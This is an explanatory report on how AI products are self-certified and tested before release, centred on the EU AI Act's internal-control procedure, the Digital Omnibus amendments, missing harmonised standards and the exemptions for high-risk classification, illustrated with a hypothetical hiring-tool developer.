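# Self-certification of AI products: how thoroughly are they tested before release?

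## What do conformity assessment and self-certification mean?

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets stated requirements, whoever carries it out. Makers of toys, lifts, radios and pacemakers go through some version of it before they sell in most large markets, and some developers of AI products now do too. In self-certification, the developer (whoever builds the product and puts it on the market under its own name) tests the product and declares on its own responsibility that it complies, with no outside examination required first. Many AI products reach buyers this way, and many others reach them without any legally required test, so how much an AI product is tested depends heavily on what its developer chooses to do. The terms and most of the arguments for self-certification come from the regulation of ordinary goods.

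### Parties, tests and statements

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain the common vocabulary. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, which are any stated needs or expectations, whether detailed or general. How detailed a requirement is matters a good deal for AI. If a rule sets a maximum temperature for a kettle's handle, the tester knows what to measure, but if it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy in a hiring system, the tester has to decide what to measure, on which applicants, and how often.

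ISO/IEC classify assessors by their relation to the product. A first party provides the product, and this group includes designers, owners and even investors. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. Consumer groups and regulators are also second parties because they represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. An audit by a hired consultant is still a first-party activity if the consultant works on the company's behalf and under its control. By that rule, an outside firm that runs an AI developer's tests under the developer's direction is doing first-party work.

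In a conformity assessment, someone selects samples or data, then tests the product by a set procedure, inspects it using professional judgement, or audits the records. Someone then reviews whether that work was adequate and decides whether the product has met the requirements. The last step is an attestation, a formal statement that it has. A first party's attestation is a declaration, usually called a "supplier's declaration of conformity", while a third party's is a certification. Strictly speaking, "self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in terms, but the word is well established, notably for US vehicles, whose makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards.

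*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that a supplier may base its declaration on tests by an independent laboratory. The supplier still signs the declaration and is responsible for it.

Three more terms complete the set:

- **Accreditation** is a check on the checkers. An accreditation body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent to do particular tasks, and leaves the products alone. In the EU, a member state may then designate an assessor as a *notified body*, which carries out third-party assessments under a given law.
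- **Type approval** is official permission to sell a whole series, which an authority grants after checking a representative example. Deka and Sarkar (2026), in *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*, describe the Japanese procedure for cars: the transport ministry reviews sample vehicles and documents and audits the manufacturer's quality control, and the manufacturer then inspects each car it builds and issues the completion certificate itself. Even here the maker does much of the checking.
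- **Market surveillance** means checks by public authorities on products already on sale, with powers to demand documents, order changes and withdraw products. The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) includes a warning against confusing it with conformity assessment, which comes before the sale.

### Why lawmakers let makers certify themselves

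According to NIST, the US standards institute, self-certification through a supplier's declaration is by far the most common form of conformity assessment for products worldwide.

The EU's reasons for allowing self-certification appear in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). The decision is part of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general framework from 2008 for harmonised rules on selling products. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the decision establishes reference provisions for use in each sector's own law, while a regulation adopted on the same day sets out the requirements for accreditation. The lawmakers' main argument was that a manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail, and so is best placed to assess the product. The European Commission went further and observed that manufacturers'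 laboratories are sometimes more competent than outside bodies, especially for new and complex products where the testing know-how stays inside the company.

That argument applies to AI with some force, since outsiders rarely have the developer's access to a model, its training data and the engineers who built it. But the developer may be less willing to look for a product's weak points, even if it knows the most about them, because it could also lose the most by finding them late in development.

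Cost and speed are the other reasons. An outside assessor charges fees and takes time, whereas a maker that assesses its own product can start selling as soon as its own work is finished. The European Parliament and Council were particularly concerned about small firms. They decided against general exemptions, which might have suggested that small firms' goods were second-rate, and instead asked lawmakers to consider such firms when choosing procedures. Under international trade rules, members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed not to apply assessment procedures more strictly than is needed for adequate confidence that a product conforms, taking account of the risks if it doesn't.

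Lawmakers are supposed to decide how far to trust the maker based on risk. The 2008 decision offers them a range of procedures, or "modules", from the least to the most stringent. Module A, internal production control, leaves the whole assessment to the maker. Its variants A1 and A2 add supervised checks on products. Under module B a notified body examines the design, and under module H it assesses the maker's entire quality system. The European Commission associated assessment by the maker alone with products of low risk and complexity.

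The modules differ in stringency, but the European Commission regards them all as leading to the same level of conformity. The CE mark, the pair of letters on goods sold in the EU, therefore has the same legal meaning whether the maker assessed the product alone or a notified body examined the design, so the letters don't show how much testing took place.

### What has to replace the outside check

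Carnahan and Phelps give the usual conditions for relying on a supplier's declaration: the consequences of a non-conforming product are minor, suitable penalties exist for selling one, or the authorities can remove it from the market. In practice, these conditions depend on standards, a file that officials can inspect, and some prospect of punishment.

A maker can declare that its product meets specific technical standards. EU product laws set "essential requirements" in fairly general terms and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and once the EU's Official Journal has cited one, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A maker can use its own solution instead, but must then show how it satisfies the law. Standards can cover too little. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a buyer wants to know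 that a coffee pot is electrically safe, but the standard covers only the cord, so a pot could pass every test and still have a dangerous heating element.

The file is for inspectors who were not present at the tests. It lists the standards the maker applied and contains design calculations, records of examinations and test reports. The maker must also be able to hand over its declaration as soon as an authority asks.

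A complete file doesn't prove that the testing was honest. Deka and Sarkar collected thirteen failures of compliance documentation in the car industry that became public between 2012 and 2024, and found that routine verification had uncovered none of them. In June 2024, for example, five Japanese manufacturers acknowledged irregularities in their applications for type designation, after the ministry had ordered 85 holders of such designations to investigate their own conduct. Toyota said it had tested seven models by methods that differed from the government's standards. False entries that routine checks catch early seldom become public scandals, so the collection can't show how often such checks succeed. It does show that paperwork can look complete even when a test was shortened or invented, including where a government reviews the application.

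The remaining deterrents to false declarations are penalties and the chance of detection. Under EU law, manufacturers and importers are liable for damage from non-compliant products, and member states must act against misuse of the CE mark and give their market surveillance authorities enough power and money. Publishing declarations can also help, because competitors, customers and researchers can then challenge them.

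Recent results from market surveillance are mixed. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products in a coordinated exercise, and more than four in ten lacked required information, such as the name and contact details of a responsible person in the EU. The check did not measure how safe the products were, but providing this information is about the easiest duty for a seller to fulfil and for an official to check. The European Commission has since been preparing a law that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a surveillance fee and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

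### An everyday case: the coffee maker

The manufacturer of an electric coffee maker can complete the whole procedure without an outside assessor, because EU law on low-voltage equipment allows it to use module A. The manufacturer works out which laws apply and picks the harmonised standards for household appliances that heat liquids. Its engineers, or a laboratory it hires, measure how hot the outer surfaces get, how much current leaks, and what happens when the heater runs without water. The manufacturer puts the drawings, risk analysis and test reports in the file. It then signs the declaration and puts the CE mark on the machine, and by doing so takes full responsibility for the machine's conformity with all applicable requirements.

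No official has seen the coffee maker at this point. If machines of that model later overheat, a surveillance authority can demand the file, test one from a shop and order the rest off the market. Injured owners can also sue.

Self-certification suits coffee makers because engineers have known the hazards for decades and agree on how to test for them. The machine sold is also the same as the one tested, and a failure such as a fire is easy to notice. AI products often lack these advantages. Their behaviour varies with what users put in, a biased ranking of job applicants may go unnoticed for years, and the developer can change the product after the sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the surrounding software and as users change their behaviour.

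### Three kinds of AI product

Which tests a developer must run depends first on what kind of product it sells.

AI may be part of a product that safety law already covers. Software that looks for tumours in scans falls under the rules for medical devices, and software that steers a car falls under the rules for vehicles. Regulators in these fields had procedures, test methods and often outside assessors long before these products used AI, and the developer has to work within that existing system.

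Some stand-alone AI systems are used in decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. They don't cause burns or electric shocks, and most had no product-safety regime of their own before the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act classes many of them as high-risk, which means it applies its fullest requirements to them. Safety functions in regulated products can also be high-risk. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the Act relies on self-certification.

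General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into many products. The coffee-maker approach is hard to apply to them because they have no single intended use to test against. They carry no CE mark of their own. The EU sets separate duties for their developers, and much of the testing follows the developers' own policies.

These kinds overlap in practice. A company may sell a hiring tool that runs on another company's general-purpose model. The seller then has to vouch for a product whose central component it did not build and may not be able to examine. This makes the case for self-certification much weaker, to the extent that it relies on the maker knowing the product best.

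Testing of general-purpose models also has its own terms. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. *Elicitation* means trying to bring out the most a model can do in a test, for example by giving it tools or removing its refusals. Without it, a low score may understate the model's abilities. A *system card* is a developer's report on the tests and safety measures behind a model's release. It resembles the coffee maker's technical file, except that the developer publishes it and has much more freedom over what to include.

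### What "thorough" means

The thoroughness of testing depends on what it covers, how much evidence the testers gather, and how independent they are. Brundage and colleagues, who propose outside audits of the companies with the most advanced models, rightly treat scope, access and independence as separate matters.

An assessment's coverage is the range of things it examines. For advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction. They also want audits to include the company's internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions, because testing one model in isolation can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

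The quantity and depth of the evidence depend on how many trials testers run, how realistic the conditions are, and how much elicitation they do. Access also matters, because a tester who can use only the public version of a product learns less than one who can interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process and the company's records.

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can have one without the other. A company's internal test team may be objective even though it reports to the executive who wants to launch the product, while a formally independent firm may have a reason to please the company because it hopes for another contract. Even when outsiders do the assessment, AI developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication if it draws on non-public information.

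A test can do well on one part and badly on another. A laboratory that examines only the cord may be independent, but it covers little of the product. A developer's own staff aren't independent, though they may produce excellent evidence because they can run thousands of trials with full access to the model. Brundage and colleagues combine the parts into a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice in AI at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

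## How does a developer certify its own high-risk system under the EU AI Act?

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the developer checks its own quality management, technical file and development process, then signs a declaration that the system complies. This procedure is called internal control, and Annex VI of the Act sets out the steps. It is the AI counterpart of module A, which the coffee-maker manufacturer used. But the manufacturer had a standard with temperatures and currents to measure, while an AI developer has to translate most of the requirements into figures itself.

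No developer has to complete the procedure yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems in products covered by sector laws, such as medical devices and lifts, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the standards, guidance and national authorities were all late.

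A hypothetical company with 60 employees sells software that reads applications for warehouse and shop jobs and gives recruiters a ranked list of applicants. Hiring appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company must follow the full procedure unless it concludes that an exemption covers its tool.

### The three checks

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out the procedure in only four short points, the first of which just introduces the others.

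The company first verifies that its quality management system, the written policies and procedures for its own work, complies with Article 17. The article lists thirteen elements, including data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. Under one element, the company must write down which examinations and tests it carries out before, during and after development, and how often. It chooses the frequency itself. It may also scale the quality management system to its size, and since the omnibus, a firm this small can satisfy some elements in a simplified way, provided it has no partner or linked enterprises.

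Next, the company examines its technical file to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for the system itself in Articles 8 to 15. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Small firms may use a shorter form, which the European Commission must provide.

| Requirement | What the file has to show for the hiring tool | What the company decides |
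|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse, and the measures against them | Which remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and a search for biases | How closely the data must resemble real applicants |
| Logs and instructions (Articles 12 and 13) | Automatic records of relevant events, and instructions that tell employers how accurate the tool is | For which groups of applicants to report results |
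| Human oversight (Article 14) | Recruiters can understand a ranking, override it and stop the tool | How to warn recruiters against trusting it too much |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | An "appropriate" level of each throughout the tool's life | What level is appropriate |

The company does this check mainly by comparing the information in the file with the requirements. Annex VI does not require it to repeat tests or run new ones. If the original tests were poor, the check will rely on poor evidence.

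Last, the company verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after the sale are consistent with the file. For instance, if the file describes tests on applications from six countries, someone should confirm that the tests took place and that the tested version is the one on sale. Annex VI doesn't specify who does this, so the engineers who built the tool can do it themselves.

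If the company built its tool on another firm's general-purpose model, Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs in order to comply. The amended wording in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also allows fines for breaching this duty. The agreement should give the company more information than the supplier's public documents do, but how much more depends on what a firm of 60 people can negotiate with a much larger supplier.

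### No set amount of testing

The Act's main rules on testing are in Article 9, which the omnibus did not change. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, gives the wording. Developers must test a high-risk system to identify the most suitable measures against its risks. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements. Developers may test at any suitable time during development but must do so before the sale, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". Tests in real-world conditions are optional.

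A metric is a quantity to measure, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen. The hiring company could measure the share of suitable applicants whom the tool ranks too low for an interview, and set the threshold at 5%. It has to define both beforehand, so it may not pick a limit after seeing which ones the tool meets. This rule is useful, but the Act sets no figure for any metric or threshold, no minimum number of test cases and no minimum test duration. It does require the file to be kept for ten years and the logs for at least six months.

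The lack of a minimum sample size matters because a company can't reliably tell a good tool from a bad one with a small test. Suppose experienced recruiters pick out 200 suitable applicants, and the tool ranks 8 of them too low. That error rate is 4%, which is under the company's 5% limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%, so the true rate could well be above the limit. If the tool ranks 200 of 5,000 suitable applicants too low, the rate is again 4%, but the interval narrows to roughly 3.5% to 4.6%, and the company can be fairly confident that the tool meets its limit.

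Comparing groups takes even more data. If those 5,000 people include only 60 over the age of 60, and the tool ranks 3 of them too low, the true error rate for older applicants could be anywhere between about 2% and 14%. The score also depends on who counts as suitable. If the recruiters who decide that are biased, a tool that copies their judgement perfectly will get an excellent score.

The company could put either the test with 200 applicants or the one with 5,000 in its file. It could also set the threshold at 15%. An official who thought the test too small or the threshold too generous would have to base the objection on the word "appropriate", and the company could dispute it. The best protection against a very lax choice may be the requirement to state the tool's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Employers can then compare products, at least if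 the sellers use the same metric.

The lawmakers knew that agreed ways to measure accuracy and robustness were lacking. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for both.

### From the declaration to the sale

After the three checks, the company draws up a declaration of conformity, which identifies the tool and states that it meets the requirements. The company then adds a digital CE mark, which users must be able to reach easily through the program's interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body helped assess the tool, its identification number follows the mark. A mark without a number therefore indicates that no notified body took part, though few buyers are likely to know this.

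The company also registers itself and the tool in an EU database. After that it can start selling, and nobody outside the company needs to have read the file.

For the next ten years the company must keep the file, the declaration and the documents on its quality management system, and hand them over if an authority makes a reasoned request. It must also give the authority access to any logs it controls. The company has to gather information about how the tool works in use. If it has reason to think the tool doesn't comply, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool.

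Under Article 99, a developer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. If the hiring company has a turnover of €6 million, its maximum fine for a breach is €180,000, and an order to take its only product off the market would probably hurt it more.

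National authorities supervise most developers. If the company had also built the general-purpose model underlying the tool, the European Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead. The omnibus gave the office detailed powers to inspect premises, order access to AI systems and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### Which systems need a notified body

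Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, worked out which procedure applies to which type of system. The rules now look like this, with the changes from the omnibus included:

| Type of system | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III | Internal control | No |
| Biometrics, if the developer fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or outside assessment, as the developer prefers | Optional |
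| Biometrics, if these do not exist or the developer applies them only in part | Assessment of the quality management system and the technical file under Annex VII | Yes |
| Lifts, medical devices and other products under the laws in Section A of Annex I | The sector's own procedure, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements | Yes, unless sector law offers a route based on standards and these also cover all of Articles 8 to 15 |
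| Cars, aircraft and, since the omnibus, machinery | Sector law alone | Depends on the sector |

Biometric systems, which include remote face recognition, are the only stand-alone systems for which the Act can require an outside assessor. Their developers cannot assess their own systems if there are no standards to follow. But Article 43 prescribes internal control for hiring tools whether or not standards exist, so a company that develops one certifies it even while there is no agreed way to measure it.

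Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the developer's quality management system and technical file, and may run its own tests. It then monitors the quality system. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years before a new assessment is due. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

For products, the original Article 43(3) had the manufacturer follow its sector's procedure, and the assessor examined the AI system's technical file as part of it. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that several of these procedures include no audit of the manufacturer's quality management. An assessor could therefore approve a learning system without checking how the manufacturer would notice if its performance got worse. The Commission's proposal for the omnibus added the audit but dropped the examination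 of the file, so in some sectors nobody outside the company would have had to examine the AI system. The final text requires both the audit and the file examination, along with surveillance afterwards.

The new Article 43(3) also settles a dispute over when a manufacturer can do without a notified body. Some sector laws allow this if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system, and no complete set exists yet.

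The omnibus took machinery out of the Act's own procedure, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can now lift individual duties under the Act where sector law already gives at least the same protection.

Assessors are another bottleneck. To become a notified body under the Act, an organisation applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks its competence and independence and then informs the Commission and the other member states. Many member states were slow to set up these authorities, and the legislators blamed this delay and the late standards for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They published no count of the authorities or assessors in place, but their transitional rule suggests they expected a shortage. Notified bodies that already work under the sector laws may assess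 high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without being designated under the Act, provided certain aspects of their independence and competence have been checked. They must apply to be designated by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect.

### The missing standards

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. If a developer follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, the burden of proof shifts to any authority that doubts the system's conformity.

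So far one standard has reached that stage. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and links it mainly to Article 17. The hiring company can use it for the first of the three checks, but there is no harmonised standard for the second, which concerns the tool itself.

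The unfinished standards cover the topics on which a tester would most want guidance. Comments on the draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), the Serbian edition of the draft. The standards on dataset quality (prEN 18284) and managing bias (prEN 18283) are also in draft. In September 2026 Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed risk management (prEN 18228) and the first part of the trustworthiness framework, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, as under development.

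Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that AI is hard to standardise for technical reasons, because a system's behaviour is partly random and depends on data, and evaluation methods are immature. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the consultation will then go into the next version. Developers get their standards sooner, but the first version may contain faults that commenters have already reported.

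Even the finished standard on accuracy may not specify how many applicants the hiring company should test. The draft sets high-level requirements for AI systems in general, which users are expected to adapt to their own field. A figure for hiring tools would more likely come from a later standard for that sector or from practice.

In the meantime, the company has several options, but none gives it the same legal protection. It can follow the draft standards and explain in its quality management system how it meets the requirements without a finished standard, as Article 17 requires. Under Article 42, if it trains and tests the tool on data that reflect the places and people the tool is meant for, the company is presumed to meet the corresponding data rule, but not the rest of Article 10. It can also use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but the European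 Commission considers that standard's aims and definitions too different from those of the Act. If harmonised standards are late, the Commission can issue "common specifications", which would have the same legal effect.

Because the law is so general, whoever writes the standards will largely decide how much testing is enough. The committee responsible, JTC 21, includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, and Commission officials attend its meetings as observers. The European Ombudsman has examined whether the process is open enough and, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the committee's work.

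### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Even if the hiring company updates its tool every month, it has to repeat the conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the sale that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

The company must do a new assessment if it starts selling the tool for deciding whom to promote, because that changes the tool's purpose. Moving a button on the screen doesn't require one. Replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one falls between these cases. The tool may then rank people differently, so the company has to test it to find out whether it still complies.

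When a system continues to learn after it is sold, changes to it do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. This makes sense, since a tool that retrains itself every night would otherwise need a new declaration each time. But a developer could describe its planned changes so broadly that hardly any update falls outside them, and for a hiring tool, no outsider reviews the description before the sale.

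If a developer puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the requirements for high-risk systems apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, one unit lawfully on the market by then is enough for the developer to keep selling others of the same type and model without certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A developer who is nearly ready in the autumn of 2027 therefore has a good reason to release early and test less. The advantage may not last long, because few AI companies can leave a product's design unchanged for years.

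### Is the procedure too heavy or too light?

Critics who consider the process too burdensome object mostly to the paperwork and uncertainty. A company of 60 people needs written policies on thirteen aspects of its work and a file covering everything from data collection to cybersecurity, and it has to prepare most of this without standards. If it guesses wrong, it may have to redo the work when the standards appear. Manufacturers in regulated sectors also complained that they would have to prove similar things twice. Legislators accepted much of this criticism. They postponed the duties, simplified the documents for smaller firms and allowed manufacturers to combine the Act's checks with those they already carry out.

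Jacobs and colleagues argue that the procedures are too light in important respects. Internal control involves no third party, and the developer assesses its quality management system only once. Annex VI doesn't provide for ongoing surveillance like that carried out by a notified body under Annex VII. They consider a single inspection inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, because one can only tell over time whether a company follows its own procedures and whether the system still meets the requirements. They also found that the procedures don't cover some risky products at all. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment under sector law, so AI safety components in them don't count as high-risk under the Act.

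The four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, so it is not surprising that they value outside assessment, but their point about time is sound. It applies especially to hiring, where rejected applicants rarely learn how the software ranked them and are in no position to complain. The developer must monitor the tool after the sale, but it also judges the results itself.

The two complaints are compatible because one is mainly about documents and the other about checks. A developer can spend months writing policies and still test its tool on only 200 applicants. Simplifying the documents, as the omnibus did, makes the procedure cheaper but doesn't improve the tests. A minimum sample size for common uses would do more to improve the evidence, and meeting it would probably cost many firms less than the paperwork does.

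Under Article 43(6), the Commission can, without a new law, require a notified body to assess hiring tools and the other stand-alone uses that now rely on internal control. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to take over.

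## What happens when developers decide for themselves whether a rule applies?

A developer that decides its system isn't high-risk can skip the whole procedure: the quality management system, the technical file, the thresholds set in advance and the declaration. The EU AI Act leaves this decision to the developer, and no authority has to approve it before the sale. If the developer gets it wrong, the system may reach the market without any of the testing the Act requires.

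A developer can conclude in two ways that a stand-alone system is not high-risk. The developer may find that the system's purpose matches none of the uses listed in Annex III, in which case it has nothing to document or register. Or it may accept that the purpose is listed but claim an exemption under Article 6(3), which requires some paperwork.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret both routes. The Act set a February 2026 deadline for the guidelines, but the draft appeared in May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High Risk Guidelines* (2026), a newsletter issue, gave the end of the year as the target for the final version. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

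### Is the use on the list?

Whether a rule applies depends on the system's intended purpose, which the developer defines through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The list of covered uses includes tools that rank applicants for recruiters, but not tools that help applicants improve their own CVs, because the employer has no control over those.

The European Commission tries to close some obvious loopholes. A developer can't avoid the rules by excluding hiring in its terms of service if its sales material shows recruiters using the product. If a developer presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them. Adding a human reviewer doesn't avoid the rules either, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

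An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can legally become its developer, and must then carry out the conformity assessment. The original developer must normally help by providing documents and technical access. But under the amended Article 25, as published by the Future of Life Institute, it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

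### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) is meant for systems that are on the list but have no material influence on decisions. To qualify, a system needs to meet only one of four conditions, and the developer doesn't have to show separately that the risk is low. The European Commission wants developers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

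A system qualifies if it performs a *narrow procedural task*, such as converting files, detecting duplicates or sorting school applications by grade level. It may categorize data but not evaluate them, so software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, does not qualify.

A system can also qualify if it *improves the result of a completed human activity*, for example by polishing a finished text or pointing out contradictions in it. The person must have finished the work, and the system must not change its substance. A system that checks an official's decision and offers a substantially different one doesn't qualify.

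The condition on *decision-making patterns* covers software that compares finished assessments with earlier ones, for instance to find inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It gives the software a somewhat larger role, because the comparison may lead someone to change the original assessment. But that person must conduct a proper review, and the software may not propose a new assessment.

Finally, a system may carry out a *preparatory task* before an assessment, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions an official will need. It may provide general background information, but not a recommendation on the individual case.

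A system can't use any of these exemptions if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their performance at work, reliability or health. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may not involve judging them. For hiring tools, this exception matters more than any of the four conditions, because most of these tools exist to evaluate applicants. It also protects recruiters, because a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses the exemption if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the people who made them.

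Developers also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless parts. If several components together materially influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails with little human involvement. The paper classes this agent as high-risk, although a separate scheduling tool would be exempt.

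Article 6(3) doesn't apply to AI in regulated products, but their manufacturers make a similar judgement when they decide whether the AI is a "safety component". Since the omnibus, software used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or efficiency, doesn't count as one. That could exempt software that shortens waiting times for a lift. But any software whose failure would endanger people still counts, whatever purpose the manufacturer gives it.

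### What the developer has to record

A developer that uses an Article 6(3) exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see the document at any time. According to the Commission, it should describe the system's purpose and explain why the system is on the list, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. None of these points requires a test, so a developer can argue that its product doesn't influence decisions even if it has never measured whether users follow the output.

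The developer must also register the exempted system in the EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 kept it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The legislators did shorten the form, so the developer must still state which condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Outsiders can therefore find out that a company claims an exemption for a "preparatory task", but not how it justifies the claim.

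If a market surveillance authority disagrees with the classification, it can order the developer to comply with the full requirements. It can also fine the developer for misclassifying the system to circumvent them. A developer that made an honest mistake would presumably have to correct it but pay no fine. The conditions are so open to interpretation that many misclassifications will look like honest mistakes.

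### Two borderline tools

Small design choices can affect whether a rule applies, as a CV-sorting tool and a note-taking tool for interviewers show. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples on its AI Act help site, covers the simplest and most intrusive versions of the CV tool and the scoring of applicants' answers. For the other versions, whether the rule applies has to be worked out from the conditions themselves.

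| Tool | What it does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| CV sorter | Extracts degrees and past jobs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| CV sorter | Lists applications by date of arrival | Exempt |
| CV sorter | Ranks applicants by how well they fit the job | High-risk |
| Note-taker | Transcribes the interview word for word | Probably exempt |
| Note-taker | Corrects the language of the interviewer's finished notes | Probably exempt |
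| Note-taker | Summarises the answers under each selection criterion | Disputable, but probably high-risk |
| Note-taker | Scores the answers | High-risk |

A CV sorter is harder to classify when it is a database with a good search function. The Commission exempts a database that recruiters can search, but it treats a tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria, such as years of experience, and receive a shortlist from online profiles and CV databases. A search for "forklift licence, two years' experience" that returns the 30 best matches out of 400 applications resembles both. The Commission's explanation isn't entirely clear, because it says the exempt database performs a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks.

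The note-taker's summary is harder to classify than its transcript. The transcript only changes the format of what the applicant said, but the summary leaves out most of a 40-minute interview, and an interviewer who compares ten applicants a week later may rely on it alone. A summary that describes someone as having "limited experience of managing people" is already evaluating that person. The developer could call this preparation, but the narrow reading that the Commission recommends weighs against that.

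Even the exempt versions can do harm if they work badly. A CV sorter that doesn't recognise foreign diplomas will leave their holders out of the search results, and a transcription tool may make errors when transcribing applicants with strong accents. The exemption depends on the tool's purpose, not its error rate, so the Act's testing rules don't require its developer to measure how often it makes mistakes.

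### How often is the answer unclear?

In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German organisation that supports the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems from various business functions under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not clearly classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could thus have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

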